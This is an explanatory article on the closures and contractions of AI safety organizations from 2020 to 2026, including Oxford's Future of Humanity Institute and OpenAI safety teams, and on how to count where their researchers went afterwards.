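# Closures and contractions of AI safety organizations, and what became of their researchers

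## Which organizations closed or shrank, and how to count what became of their staff

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing artificial intelligence from causing severe harm through accident, misuse or systems that people can no longer control. Since 2020, a fair number of organizations doing this work have shut, dropped research teams or run out of money. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which helped start several of the field's lines of research, closed in April 2024. When such an organization fails, do its staff leave the field or move to other jobs within it?

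### What the work is and who pays for it

Technical researchers test what AI models can do, study how they work internally and look for training methods that make them follow people's intentions. Governance researchers work on laws and standards, and advocates take the proposals to legislators. "Field-builders" recruit and train people for the other three groups. These people work in universities and nonprofits, in the companies that build the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others), and in government.

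Companies and governments pay for their own safety staff, though some of their budgets are small. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the US government's testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Universities and nonprofits rely mainly on donations, and a handful of donors supply most of the money.

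According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list of these donors kept by the grant platform Manifund and updated on 1 November, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $409 million across 232 grants in 2025. That was roughly 72% of the $566 million or so that all the listed funders gave that year. Longview Philanthropy came next with $60 million, then the Survival and Flourishing Fund with $35 million. The listed funders are expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that has a large stake in OpenAI and gave nothing in 2025. These totals are rough because some money is counted twice when funders give through one another, and because Coefficient Giving's $1 billion covers catastrophic risks in general, not only AI.

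Funding has still grown steeply. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites estimates of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017, and about $40 million in 2019 from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. But the number of big donors has grown much less than the amount they give. In the version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* on the forum LessWrong, the compiler says that the big funders, except for the OpenAI Foundation, have been around for a long time.

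The list also makes the funders look more independent of each other than they are. Different people evaluate the applications, but several of the funders share a donor, Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from him and Cari Tuna. He also put up $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026, and he is a funder of Lightcone Commons, a new pooled fund.

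The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, makes a stronger claim about concentration. In its newsletter *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, the Center for AI Safety calls Anthropic's leadership "roughly" the "sole funder" of the field's organizations. Manifund's figures do not bear that out, given where Coefficient Giving gets its money. The claim may come closer to the truth later: Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their equity, and the company went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. (The Center had led a public statement against Anthropic the day before, so it was hardly a neutral observer.)

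For a small group, the number of funders it can apply to matters more than the total funding available. Only six of the thirteen funders on Manifund's list take general applications, and those six account for about $142 million, or 8%, of the money expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving runs open calls on set themes but usually finds its grantees itself. A small nonprofit can therefore depend on three or four funding decisions a year, any of which may come late.

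Whether an organization survives the wait for new money depends on its runway, the number of months it can keep going at current spending. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, appealed for donations when the group had 30 days left. Arkose held calls with machine-learning professionals about moving into safety research. Over a year, it applied to all the major funders of such work and got little or no feedback. It gave up in 2025, the same year Coefficient Giving made its $409 million of grants.

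Funders also take cues from each other. While AI Safety Support, an Australian charity, was waiting for a fund to decide on a grant, a private donor who could have paid for a whole year held back. According to the charity's head, the donor assumed that the fund had found something wrong. The fund was actually short of money. Separately, the Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but according to Manifund that money seems not to have materialized.

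### Closure, contraction and team dissolution

"Failure" covers events that affect staff in quite different ways. A closure is the legal or practical end of an organization, after which it employs nobody. The Future of Humanity Institute's closing page describes a slow closure, in which its host faculty froze hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute shut on 16 April 2024.

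A contraction is a cut in staff or programmes at an organization that continues to exist. The US testing centre, originally the US AI Safety Institute and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), fits this definition imperfectly. The Associated Press found that it has lost staff and stopped publishing its research. It has also had no permanent head since July 2026, when its director resigned after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Nobody has announced a cut, but ending publication is in practice the loss of a programme, whatever the centre's budget.

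A team dissolution ends one team inside a larger organization. The team's members may then move to other teams, lose their jobs or leave. Outsiders cannot always tell whether a team has been dissolved. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. The team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm. Dent (2026) relayed the reported reason in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed.

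The two accounts differ less than they seem to. The Financial Times reported that senior employees were moving to existing teams to handle cyber and biological threats, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson told the same outlet that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety. Much of the disagreement is over whether this arrangement is still a team. That matters little for counting people, since either way one has to find out what the members now do.

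Some departures fall outside these categories. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", after they had accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). These were individual dismissals that did not end a team. A change of management does not count by itself either. OpenAI merged safety and research under one vice-president in July 2026 while its head of safety was leaving, as Stan (2026) described in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, but a new reporting line does not eliminate anyone's job. A spin-out is also a separate case, because the team leaves its parent together and continues under a new, independent employer.

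The table gives the events from 2020 to November 2026 in order of date. A dash marks a missing head count.

| Date | Organization | Kind of event | Stated cause | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | FTX Future Fund | Closure | Collapse of the crypto exchange FTX, whose founders paid for it | 5 |
| About 2023 | AI Safety Support | Contraction (main activities on indefinite pause) | Lack of funds; burnout | — |
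| 2024 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Contraction (technical research cut back) | Judged that the research was unlikely to succeed in time; turned to policy and public communication | — |
| April 2024 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Closure, after a freeze from 2020 | Administrative conflict with its faculty; contracts not renewed | — |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment team | Team dissolution | Work spread across other research teams | — |
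| October 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness team | Team dissolution | Members moved to other teams as its head left | — |
| 2025 | Center for AI Policy | Closure | Lack of funds | — |
| Mid-2025 | Arkose | Closure | Lack of funds | — |
| July 2025 | Global Priorities Institute, Oxford | Closure | None on its closing page | — |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment team | Team dissolution | Routine reorganization | 6 or 7 |
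| July 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness team | Reported team dissolution; OpenAI denies it | "Streamlining" | — |
| 2026 | CAISSI, US government | Contraction | None | — |
| August 2026 | Long-Term Future Fund | Closure; a new fund took its place | Partly friction over some kinds of grant | — |
| 2026 | Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | Contraction (apparently winding down) | None; most of the money is spent | — |

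Shortage of money is a stated cause in only four of the fourteen rows. In the others, a university faculty, a company's management or the organization's own leaders made the decision to close or cut back. The cause matters for staff because a researcher whose employer ran out of money may be looking for work just when other funders are refusing too, while a member of a dissolved company team often still has a salary. Stated causes need some caution, though. An organization that cites a lack of funds may lack them because funders had doubts about it, and some organizations give no reason. On its closing page, the Global Priorities Institute reviews seven years of papers and workshops but does not say why it closed.

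The table is incomplete. It omits any small project that stopped without an announcement and any researcher whose personal grant ended. The Long-Term Future Fund made between 100 and 200 grants a year through 2024 but only 20 in 2025, according to the public database that Manifund consulted. Some of its past grantees were individuals, and any who could not renew would have lost their livelihood, just as Arkose's staff did, without an organization closing.

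### The counting rule

The dashes in the last column mark missing head counts. Without a head count there is no denominator, and it is easy to name six former colleagues who found good jobs and conclude that everybody did. The count therefore has to start from a staff list at a stated date and include everyone on it, even people who later prove hard to find.

The date of the staff list can change the count. At the Future of Humanity Institute, a list from April 2024 would leave out anyone who left during the four years of the freeze. A list from 2019 would include them, along with others who would have moved on anyway. Where trouble built up slowly, the earlier date is safer, because it is better to count some ordinary job changes than to risk missing the people the trouble drove away. A displaced researcher is anyone whose post ended, or who left after a freeze, a cut or an announced closure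 had begun.

The next step is to find each person's latest known post from public sources and to put the person in exactly one group:

- safety work outside AI companies, whether at a nonprofit, a university or a funder, or independently
- safety work at an AI company
- safety work in government
- other work at an AI company, such as building products or making models more capable
- another cause, for example animal welfare or global health
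- unrelated work
- untraced, which means that no public record of later work turned up

People are grouped by the work they do, not by their employer's reputation. Someone with two posts is grouped by the main one. After a contraction or a team dissolution, the count also includes people who kept a job at the same organization, grouped by their present work.

A move to another job working on AI safety counts as a relocation, and a move to any other job counts as an exit, even if the job involves AI. For example, an engineer who leaves a safety nonprofit for a company team that makes models faster has exited, even if much of what they learned at the nonprofit is useful in the new job.

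People disagree about how to count safety jobs at AI companies. Some see them as the same work with better equipment, while others see them as contributing to what the field exists to restrain. Counting can't settle that disagreement, so the rule is to report the result both ways.

Suppose an invented organization has 20 people on its starting list. Years later, 9 do safety work outside AI companies, 4 do safety work at an AI company, 2 do other work at an AI company, 1 works on another cause and 4 are untraced. Nobody went into government or unrelated work. Thirteen people are known to have stayed in the field (9 + 4) and three are known to have left it (2 + 1).

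The share of the cohort that stayed in the field is between 65% (13 of 20), if all 4 untraced people left, and 85% (17 of 20), if all 4 stayed. In general, with N people in the cohort, S known to have stayed and U untraced, the share that stayed is between S/N and (S + U)/N. If company safety jobs do not count as staying, S falls from 13 to 9, and the range becomes 45% to 65%.

The two ranges overlap only at 65%. In this example, the disagreement over company jobs matters about as much as the missing people, because reclassifying four jobs moves both ends of the range by 20 points, and the four untraced people make each range 20 points wide.

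Leaving out the untraced staff may well overstate the share who stayed in the field. In the example, it gives 13 of 16, or 81%, which is near the top of the range and would be right for the whole cohort only if the untraced had stayed at the same rate as the traced. People who stay in the field publish papers, appear on staff pages and speak at conferences, while somebody who went to work for a bank may leave no public trace that connects the new job with the old one. Suppose that 14 of the 20 stayed, and that a search finds 13 of them but only 3 of the 6 who left. These are the same counts as in the example, so the traced-only figure is still 81%, but the true figure is 70%.

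The range spans the best and worst cases for the people nobody could find. It is not a statistical margin of error, and it doesn't show whether the closure caused anyone to leave. It also limits comparisons between organizations. If a second group of 20 had no untraced members and 14 had stayed, its 70% would fall inside the first group's 65% to 85%, and nobody could tell which group had kept more of its people in the field. Small teams make the range even less precise. At the FTX Future Fund, which had five people, a single untraced person would widen it by 20 points.

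## Three accounts of what a closure does to its researchers

Counting former staff shows how many still work on AI safety, but not why the others stopped. People who have written or spoken about these closures, most of them former staff, disagree about what happens to the researchers. Some expect them to continue the same work for a new employer. Others expect them to take whatever job pays. Still others think the damage comes earlier, and that by the time an organization closes, its people have already left or lost hope.

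Most of the speakers were discussing one case, not offering a general theory. Toby Ord was giving a eulogy in a pub, Jason Green-Lowe was asking for donations, and Nate Soares was telling supporters that a research project had disappointed him. The relocation, exit and prior-decline accounts extend such remarks to closures in general by adding premises the speakers may not accept. All three accounts can be true, of different organizations or of different people at the same one.

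### Relocation: the work goes on under other employers

Ord, a philosopher on the senior staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), organized the gathering that his colleagues now call the institute's "wake". The journalist Tom Ough summarizes Ord's speech in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024). Ord called the institute's death "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause. He said that FHI had achieved a lot and that its offspring were alive and well. He concluded that maybe nothing would replace the particular kind of organization FHI had been, but maybe that was okay.

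After the wake, Ord posted the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement on its website. The institute claimed to have inspired a "vibrant ecosystem of organizations" where people could explore its questions, and predicted that its alumni "will continue to research these questions" in Oxford and elsewhere.

The argument assumes that researchers who lose a post keep their skills, their contacts and their conviction that the work matters, and that any employer can provide a salary and a desk. It also assumes that other employers exist and want to hire them. According to the closing statement, "leading AI labs, government agencies, nonprofits, and specialized academic research centers" now pursue topics that were once precariously placed at the edge of one philosophy department. If all this holds, a closure disrupts its researchers' work for some months and the field keeps nearly everyone.

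The premise about conviction has some support. Anders Sandberg, one of FHI's earliest researchers, says in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that the institute hired people on contracts of two or three years. He thought this filtered for those who "truly loved the intellectual work" rather than careerists. People who accepted poor job security to work on a subject seem unlikely to drop it because a contract ends.

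There were also other employers, since funding for AI safety was growing steeply. FHI also regularly started work on a neglected topic and then let others take it over. Its AI governance team, for example, had been independent for about three years when the institute closed.

It is much less certain that those employers want these particular people. A topic can flourish while some of the people who began it can't find work on it. An AI company that needs engineers to test its models has no obvious use for somebody who spent five years on the ethics of the far future. Sandberg concedes that many of FHI's successors "are not FHI-like or have different goals".

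"Alumni" is also imprecise here, since it covers everyone who worked at the institute in its nineteen years, including people who left long before the trouble started. When Ough describes where the staff went after the closure, he names four senior researchers and the founder, Nick Bostrom, but doesn't list the junior researchers or administrators.

The eulogy and the statement also came from the same man, so they count as one source. Oxford took a similar view, telling Ough that "researchers elsewhere across the University" were likely to continue the institute's work, but the university had just closed the institute and had its own reasons to say so.

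The best reply is that researchers can relocate without finding the same job again. The counting rule treats a philosopher who moves from studying the far future to AI governance as having relocated. Bostrom told Ough that he had looked for "brainpower especially", and for people willing to work where no clear method existed yet. People hired on those grounds should adapt better than most. This reply is fairly persuasive for FHI, but much less so for an organization that hires narrow specialists.

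### Exit: people need a salary, and a team does not come back

When AI Safety Support, the Australian charity, announced its indefinite pause, a commenter on the notice warned that reviving the work later would be hard because "people who don't get paid tend to quit and move on." Unlike Ord's eulogy, this is a general claim, and it doesn't depend on what caused the pause. The commenter blamed only a lack of money, while the charity's head said burnout had also contributed.

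Green-Lowe made the same point about his own staff when the Center for AI Policy, the advocacy group he directed in Washington, had enough money left for one month. "None of us are independently wealthy," he wrote, adding that they could not work for free however important the work was. Some were already looking for other jobs, with his encouragement.

Researchers who lose a job at one safety organization can look for work at another, so the exit account holds only if the wait for another safety job outlasts their savings and jobs outside the field are easier to get in the meantime. Both conditions are plausible when funders become cautious at the same time, because the funding refusals that closed one organization may also stop others from hiring. Someone who takes a job outside the field in the third month then has new colleagues and perhaps a better salary, and would have to give these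 up to return when a safety job opens in the ninth month.

The account also includes the claim that nobody can simply reassemble a team after its members have scattered. In 2024 Green-Lowe needed about 80 hours to identify and recruit one employee, and only about one hour to raise the money for that employee's first year. At that rate, replacing his team of ten would take 800 hours, or 20 full working weeks for one person, before any training began. He expected to have to replace some staff even if donors rescued the Center.

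New recruits would not have their predecessors' contacts, either. A reader commenting on *The Center for AI Policy has shut down*, a post-mortem by a former staff member, called the closure a shame because "building relationships and reputational capital doesn't come easy". Sandberg quotes an FHI member who similarly thought there was "no cookie-cutter template" for another FHI, because the research institute had depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture.

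But all of this could be true even if every member of the team had found a new safety job within a month. Ord, after all, granted that nothing might replace FHI. Much of the exit account's evidence that the field lost researchers shows only that it lost a team.

The evidence that people leave the field is weaker. "Move on" doesn't specify whether they left it, and neither does Green-Lowe's remark that much of the Center's original team, who were unpaid volunteers, quit and went to "other projects". The post-mortem's author planned to keep supporting AI safety advocacy and had put together a package of the Center's internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a successor.

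A defender of the account could answer that people like the Center's three government relations staff could leave AI safety without changing their convictions, because their old line of work was still open to them and paid better. Each had at least a decade of experience on Capitol Hill, and they had also worked for a drone delivery company, a wireless industry association and a trade association for first responders. The Center paid its team well below the market rate.

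They may also have had few places to go within the field. The post-mortem's author estimates that AI governance has three to five researchers for every advocate. *The Center for AI Policy has shut down* attributes the closure partly to the Center's own hiring mistakes and partly to funders who set a very high bar for advocacy and favoured research. Either cause could make it harder for former staff to find work in the field. Funders who doubted the Center might also doubt its staff, and funders who avoid advocacy won't pay another advocacy group to hire them. The exit account is therefore most convincing for people whose skills are in demand outside AI safety but who have few posts open to them within it.

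### Prior decline: the closure comes last

Sandberg's report also contains evidence for a quite different view. He writes that the hiring and fundraising freeze that began in 2020 led to "the eventual loss of lead researchers" and especially of junior ones. These departures had severely reduced the institute before its faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who joined in 2019, told Ough that it had felt as if FHI "was dying a slow death".

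On this account, an organization first loses something it can't do without, such as permission to hire or its leaders' faith in the research. People then leave one at a time, and each departure gives the rest less reason to stay. Few researchers remain by the closing date, so a count that starts then will find few exits. The closure didn't cause the earlier departures, because they came before it.

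A freeze can empty an institute even if nobody resigns. Sandberg's guess was that FHI offered extensions to about 30% of the people it hired when their first contracts ran out. Imagine an institute with 20 researchers, all on first contracts of up to three years, that renews contracts at this rate and may not hire. Within three years it has six researchers. In ordinary times new recruits would have filled the gaps and the same turnover would have looked healthy. (The real institute had long-serving staff and negotiated occasional exceptions to the freeze, so its numbers would not have followed this pattern exactly.)

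More money would not have helped FHI much. Coefficient Giving granted it £13.3 million in 2018, but according to Sandberg, much of the money went unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process new hires and then stopped hiring altogether.

At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked on AI alignment since about 2003, the leaders' confidence declined first. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the line of research that had most excited him had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. This was partly because they thought advanced AI might arrive before such slow work could produce results.

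Some of the staff on that research were leaving for different work, while others were trying to rescue it or turning to new experiments. Lack of money can't explain the change, since MIRI had received about $6.4 million in support that year and held no formal fundraiser that winter. MIRI made the larger cut to its technical research in 2024.

Events happened in a similar order in the two cases, but different things had gone wrong. Sandberg still saw promise in FHI's research and thought the institute could have achieved far more if circumstances had allowed it to continue. Soares gave up on his project while MIRI still had money and staff.

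A decline of this kind may not be separate from the closure that follows. Every former FHI staff member whom Ough interviewed believed that the freeze and other restrictions were meant to stifle the institute's work. If they were right, the closure effectively began in 2020, and a researcher who left in 2021 was displaced by it as much as one whose contract ran out in 2024. The definition of a displaced researcher reflects this view by including anyone who left after a freeze began.

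A different reason to doubt Soares's verdict is that it may have contributed to the decline it describes. A leader who loses faith in a project can end it for colleagues who haven't. Soares was uncertain whether the research had failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or flaws in the theory, and he and many others at MIRI still had some hope in the theory.

For FHI, the best reply is that the timing determines what could have helped, whatever the faculty intended. A job offer or an emergency grant in April 2024 would have come too late for everyone who had already left. For MIRI, the reply is that Soares was judging his own project in public, before an audience that included his donors. He had every incentive to be generous, so his judgment that it had "largely failed" is hard to dismiss.

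### Where the predictions differ

Departure dates are a fairly direct test of the prior-decline account, which gains support if most of an organization's researchers left in the years before it closed. The dates are much less useful for distinguishing relocation from exit, because under both accounts researchers leave when their pay stops or when the closure becomes certain.

The months after the last salary payment are more informative. A researcher who relocates should have little or no gap before the next job, while the exit account implies a longer gap and then a job outside the field. But public records seldom show income, and a gap on a CV may just as well reflect a sabbatical, a period of living on savings or an unannounced grant.

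Comparing senior and junior staff is a weak test of the three accounts, because juniors would fare worse under all of them. Juniors have fewer contacts, so they should take longer to find another safety post. They probably have smaller savings, so they can't wait as long for one. An organization in slow decline may also lose more of its juniors than of its senior staff, since Sandberg singles out the junior researchers among FHI's losses. A finding that juniors suffered more would therefore help distinguish the accounts only if it also showed when they left and what they did next.

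The fate of the research needs to be assessed separately from the fate of the researchers, because the two can differ. The MIRI researchers who turned to new experiments stayed in the field, but their old project lost its place there. Research can also continue after a researcher leaves, if they had published enough for strangers to take it up.

People leave AI safety jobs all the time, so the most useful test, and probably the hardest to run, is to compare the exit rate after a closure with the rate at organizations that stayed open. Suppose a tenth of the staff at comparable open organizations leave the field within two years. If a tenth of the staff at a closed organization also leave, the closure has apparently driven nobody out, and the relocation account looks right. If a third leave, the exit account looks right.

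On the prior-decline account, the measured rate at which researchers leave the field depends on the date of the staff list. A list from the closing day should give an ordinary rate, and a list from before the trouble began should give a higher one, at least if some of the people who left early also left the field. The table sets out what each account predicts.

| Question | Relocation | Exit | Prior decline |
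|---|---|---|---|
| When do people leave? | Around the closing date, often with a new post arranged | When pay stops or the end looks certain | Over the years before the closing date |
| How long do they go without income? | Briefly or not at all | For months, often until savings run low | Briefly for those who leave early; perhaps longer for the last to go |
| How do senior and junior staff differ? | Both find safety posts, senior staff sooner | Juniors leave the field more often, as do people with better-paid careers outside it | More of the juniors leave before the closing date, so the final staff list is mostly senior |
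| What happens to the research? | It continues at new employers | It stops, unless the team moves together | It has moved or stopped before the closing date |
| How does the exit rate compare with organizations that stayed open? | About the same | Clearly higher | About the same from a closing-day staff list; higher from a list that predates the trouble |

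## Did people leave before the closure? The two Oxford institutes

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had lost much of its staff well before Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy closed it in April 2024. The largest group to go, its AI governance team, left together in 2021 and continued its work as an independent organization. The timing of FHI's departures therefore fits the prior-decline account, but people who left early didn't necessarily leave the field. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), also at Oxford, closed fifteen months after FHI, and much less is on record about it.

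### From forty staff to closure

For its first few years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides its director, Nick Bostrom. It grew after his book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. Coefficient Giving granted it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, much of which went unspent. Sandberg writes that the donation behind the second grant was the largest in the faculty's history at the time.

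In 2018 FHI also set up a scheme to fund doctoral students and the Research Scholars Programme, which gave promising young researchers two years at the institute. Staff peaked at about 40 shortly before the pandemic. The office was fullest in October 2019, and Sandberg recalls that he often failed to reach his room because colleagues drew him into research conversations on the way.

Some of those colleagues were already worried. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) describes a shared document from 2019 in which staff listed threats to FHI's survival and voted on them. Many suggested some kind of administrative trouble, such as a hiring freeze.

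FHI could not take on new research scholars after the freeze began in late 2020. Each scholar stayed two years, so anyone who had started before the freeze would have finished by about the end of 2022.

Other researchers were on short contracts too. In the chapter of his final report called "So, you want to start another FHI?", Sandberg lists these contracts among the reasons for the institute's success. He explains that a university can hardly ever dismiss anyone, so short contracts were the only way to take a chance on unusual people. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), a personal post about the closure, he writes more frankly that the high turnover was "not great career-wise" and "really bit us once we could not hire". His approach therefore works only as long as the host lets the institute recruit.

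In 2021 FHI's largest team, the AI governance team that Allan Dafoe had started in 2017, left the university and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. According to Sandberg, it left to escape restrictions that the faculty's administration had imposed. Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021.

Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations posts, left in June 2022. Ough reports that the headcount had by then fallen back to where it was when she arrived in 2017, though he doesn't give the number. So 22 months before the institute closed, it had already lost all its net growth since the big grant.

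FHI struggled to keep going in its last two years. The faculty lent it a part-time administrator, who covered a fraction of Singh's hours. The institute could no longer update its own website. It lost any hope of new money from the crypto exchange FTX when the exchange collapsed in autumn 2022. Senior staff discussed handing the management to a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty or leaving the university altogether, but none of it happened, partly because they valued their connection with Oxford.

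In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. In March 2024 a university IT worker came to Lewis Hammond's desk and asked for the computer back, which is how Hammond learned that FHI was closing. The institute closed on 16 April.

The governance team gave up its place at Oxford and kept its staff together. The people who stayed kept Oxford for another three years and then lost the institute. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. Had he done so, about 40 people would have needed new posts at once, which sounds worse than a slow decline. But they would have been looking as a group, soon after a major funder had made its largest commitment to them, and one team did show that a move was possible. (It may have been harder for the philosophers, whose careers depend more on a university affiliation.)

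### What each side blamed

FHI's staff mostly blamed the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that the faculty had "a very different cultural mindset": it would hire someone to teach ancient philosophy and, 40 years later, hire a replacement to teach the same thing. FHI wanted to change its research topics and recruit people quickly. Niel Bowerman, its assistant director from 2015 to 2017, thought the two sides measured success differently. The faculty cared about well-cited papers in prestigious journals, he said, while FHI cared about ideas that could improve the world. Several staff members said that relations got worse after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. (He declined to comment.)

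FHI staff joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Jan Kulveit, who worked at FHI from 2018 to 2023, led a project that forecast the spread of Covid-19. A philanthropic funder offered money to extend the forecasts to the whole world, but the extension never went ahead because accepting the money through the university proved too difficult, partly because it would have gone to outside software engineers.

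Oxford has said very little about the closure. It told Ough in a statement that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided after such a review to close FHI. According to Bostrom, the university's stated reason was that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. That is believable, since Oxford staff presumably had to handle the 308 emails too. But FHI had unspent money that might have paid for more administrators, and the faculty's own freeze was an obstacle to hiring them.

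In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had made a racist claim about intelligence. Oxford suspended him during an investigation that ended in his favour that August. Bostrom told Ough that the university had denied any link between the email and the closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

Some of the most serious criticism of FHI came from its own staff. In his resignation letter, which he showed to Ough, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put little effort into communicating with his staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that the institute had suffered for it. Cotton-Barratt later said he had hoped the letter would help FHI improve.

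Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator of the institute, wrote that in his time it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Many of the offences were petty. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. Once they forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest, and the faculty ended up paying the monthly bill.

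Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that Bostrom, an autocratic leader, had overridden signs that something was wrong. She added that stubbornness may suit a philosopher but not the head of an institute in a politically difficult position.

Sandberg concedes much of this in the final report. In the chapter "Where we failed", he writes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics" to build a stable relationship with the faculty. Several times it misjudged how other parts of the university would take a message. It also outgrew its informal structure and, in his opinion, "somewhat failed" to replace it. Sandberg had worked there for most of its existence and blames the faculty for suffocating it, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate FHI's mistakes.

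The faculty's later leadership also doesn't seem solely to blame. Ó hÉigeartaigh was at FHI by 2012, when he helped start a sister institute at Cambridge, so the friction he describes goes back years before the 2018 change of chair. Later attempts to fix the relationship made it worse. FHI asked Coefficient Giving to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which was poorly received. Cotton-Barratt's letter somehow reached the faculty, though not through him, and Bostrom said this set FHI back administratively by about a year.

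The two explanations are fairly compatible. The faculty made the decisions that ended FHI, and by then FHI had given the faculty's leaders few reasons to defend it. For the researchers, it probably mattered more that a lack of money did not cause the closure, since their main funder had not lost interest in their subject.

### Where the five best-known researchers went

Ough reports what five researchers did after the closure. His 2024 magazine article and 2025 book list different jobs for one of them, Toby Ord, who had changed jobs in between. The table uses the counting rule to assign each person to a group.

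| Person | Latest post that Ough reports | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | Forethought Foundation, a nonprofit in Oxford (2025) | Safety work outside AI companies |
| Eric Drexler | Work on AI governance and strategy, employer not named (2025) | Safety work outside AI companies |
| Stuart Armstrong | Co-founder and chief mathematician of a start-up trying to build safe AI (2025) | Safety work at an AI company |
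| Anders Sandberg | Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, Stockholm (2025) | Another cause |
| Nick Bostrom | No new post; promoting a book (2024) | Unresolved |

Ord went to the Oxford Martin School, another part of the university, where he worked on AI governance. He then joined Forethought, which studies the world's transition to superintelligent AI and is not affiliated with Oxford. Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar who assisted him at FHI, also works there. Ough describes this as some of "the old band" getting back together. It is some evidence against the claim that a scattered team never reassembles, although two people are a small part of a staff that once numbered about 40.

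Sandberg seems to have had no gap. On the day he handed in his laptop, he wrote in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* that he was already planning to spend more time at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, which houses the Mimir centre. He hoped Mimir would become something like FHI for northern Europe.

He is hard to classify, though. An undated podcast page, Unnatural Selection's *Neurotech*, also places him in Stockholm and lists his subjects there, including unlikely but severe risks, the ethics of human enhancement and the very distant future. Little of that is specifically AI safety, so by the rule he has left the field. But these were also among his main subjects at FHI, so counting his move as an exit mostly shows that FHI was never purely an AI safety organization.

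Bostrom told Ough that he was "a free man" and had had enough of academia. Ough sees no prospect of Bostrom giving up his field. But Bostrom had no new employer at that point, and his latest book, *Deep Utopia*, is about what life might be like if superintelligent AI turns out well. That subject is related to AI safety but not quite the same, so his case remains unresolved.

Three of the five stayed, one left and one is unresolved, so the share that stayed is between 60% and 80%. If a safety job at an AI company doesn't count, Armstrong didn't stay and the range falls to 40% to 60%. Ough concludes that FHI's researchers "largely ended up in the same field". He is right if the field is the study of humanity's long-term prospects, since that covers all five. The newest of these posts dates from 2025, and the five researchers' 2026 jobs are unconfirmed.

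These five were the well-known ones, however, and could expect a response when they looked for work. Ord had written a successful book, and Drexler had a reputation in nanotechnology from before FHI. What happened to them is poor evidence of what happened to a research scholar whose two-year term ended in 2021.

Growth in the field did not guarantee researchers a job either. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced the Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, promising a "vibrant community for big-picture thinking" about AI. The lab had an entirely new staff, and Ough assumes that the university meant it to replace FHI.

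### Two starting dates, two answers

The FHI staff list could date from the peak of about 2019, before the freeze, or from early 2024, between the faculty's decision to close the institute and the closure itself. Both counts below start from Ough's two accounts, so "unresolved" includes people whose later work a longer search could well find.

I assume the five researchers above were part of the 2019 cohort, a staff of about 40. Ough doesn't say when Armstrong left, but Armstrong had been at FHI since 2011. The governance team also belongs in this cohort. Its size when it spun out is unclear, so in the second row of the table I assume ten people for illustration and count them all as having stayed in AI safety.

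Ough names five people who were there at or near the end in 2024: Bostrom, Sandberg, Ord, Drexler and Hammond. There may have been others. He doesn't report what Hammond did next, so the next steps of two of the five remain unresolved.

| Cohort | Size | Stayed in AI safety | Left it | Unresolved | Share that stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of about 2019 | 40 | 3 | 1 | 36 | 8% to 98% |
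| The same, assuming a governance team of ten | 40 | 13 | 1 | 26 | 33% to 98% |
| Named staff in early 2024 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 40% to 80% |

If company safety jobs don't count as staying, the first range becomes 5% to 95% and the second 30% to 95%. The third doesn't change.

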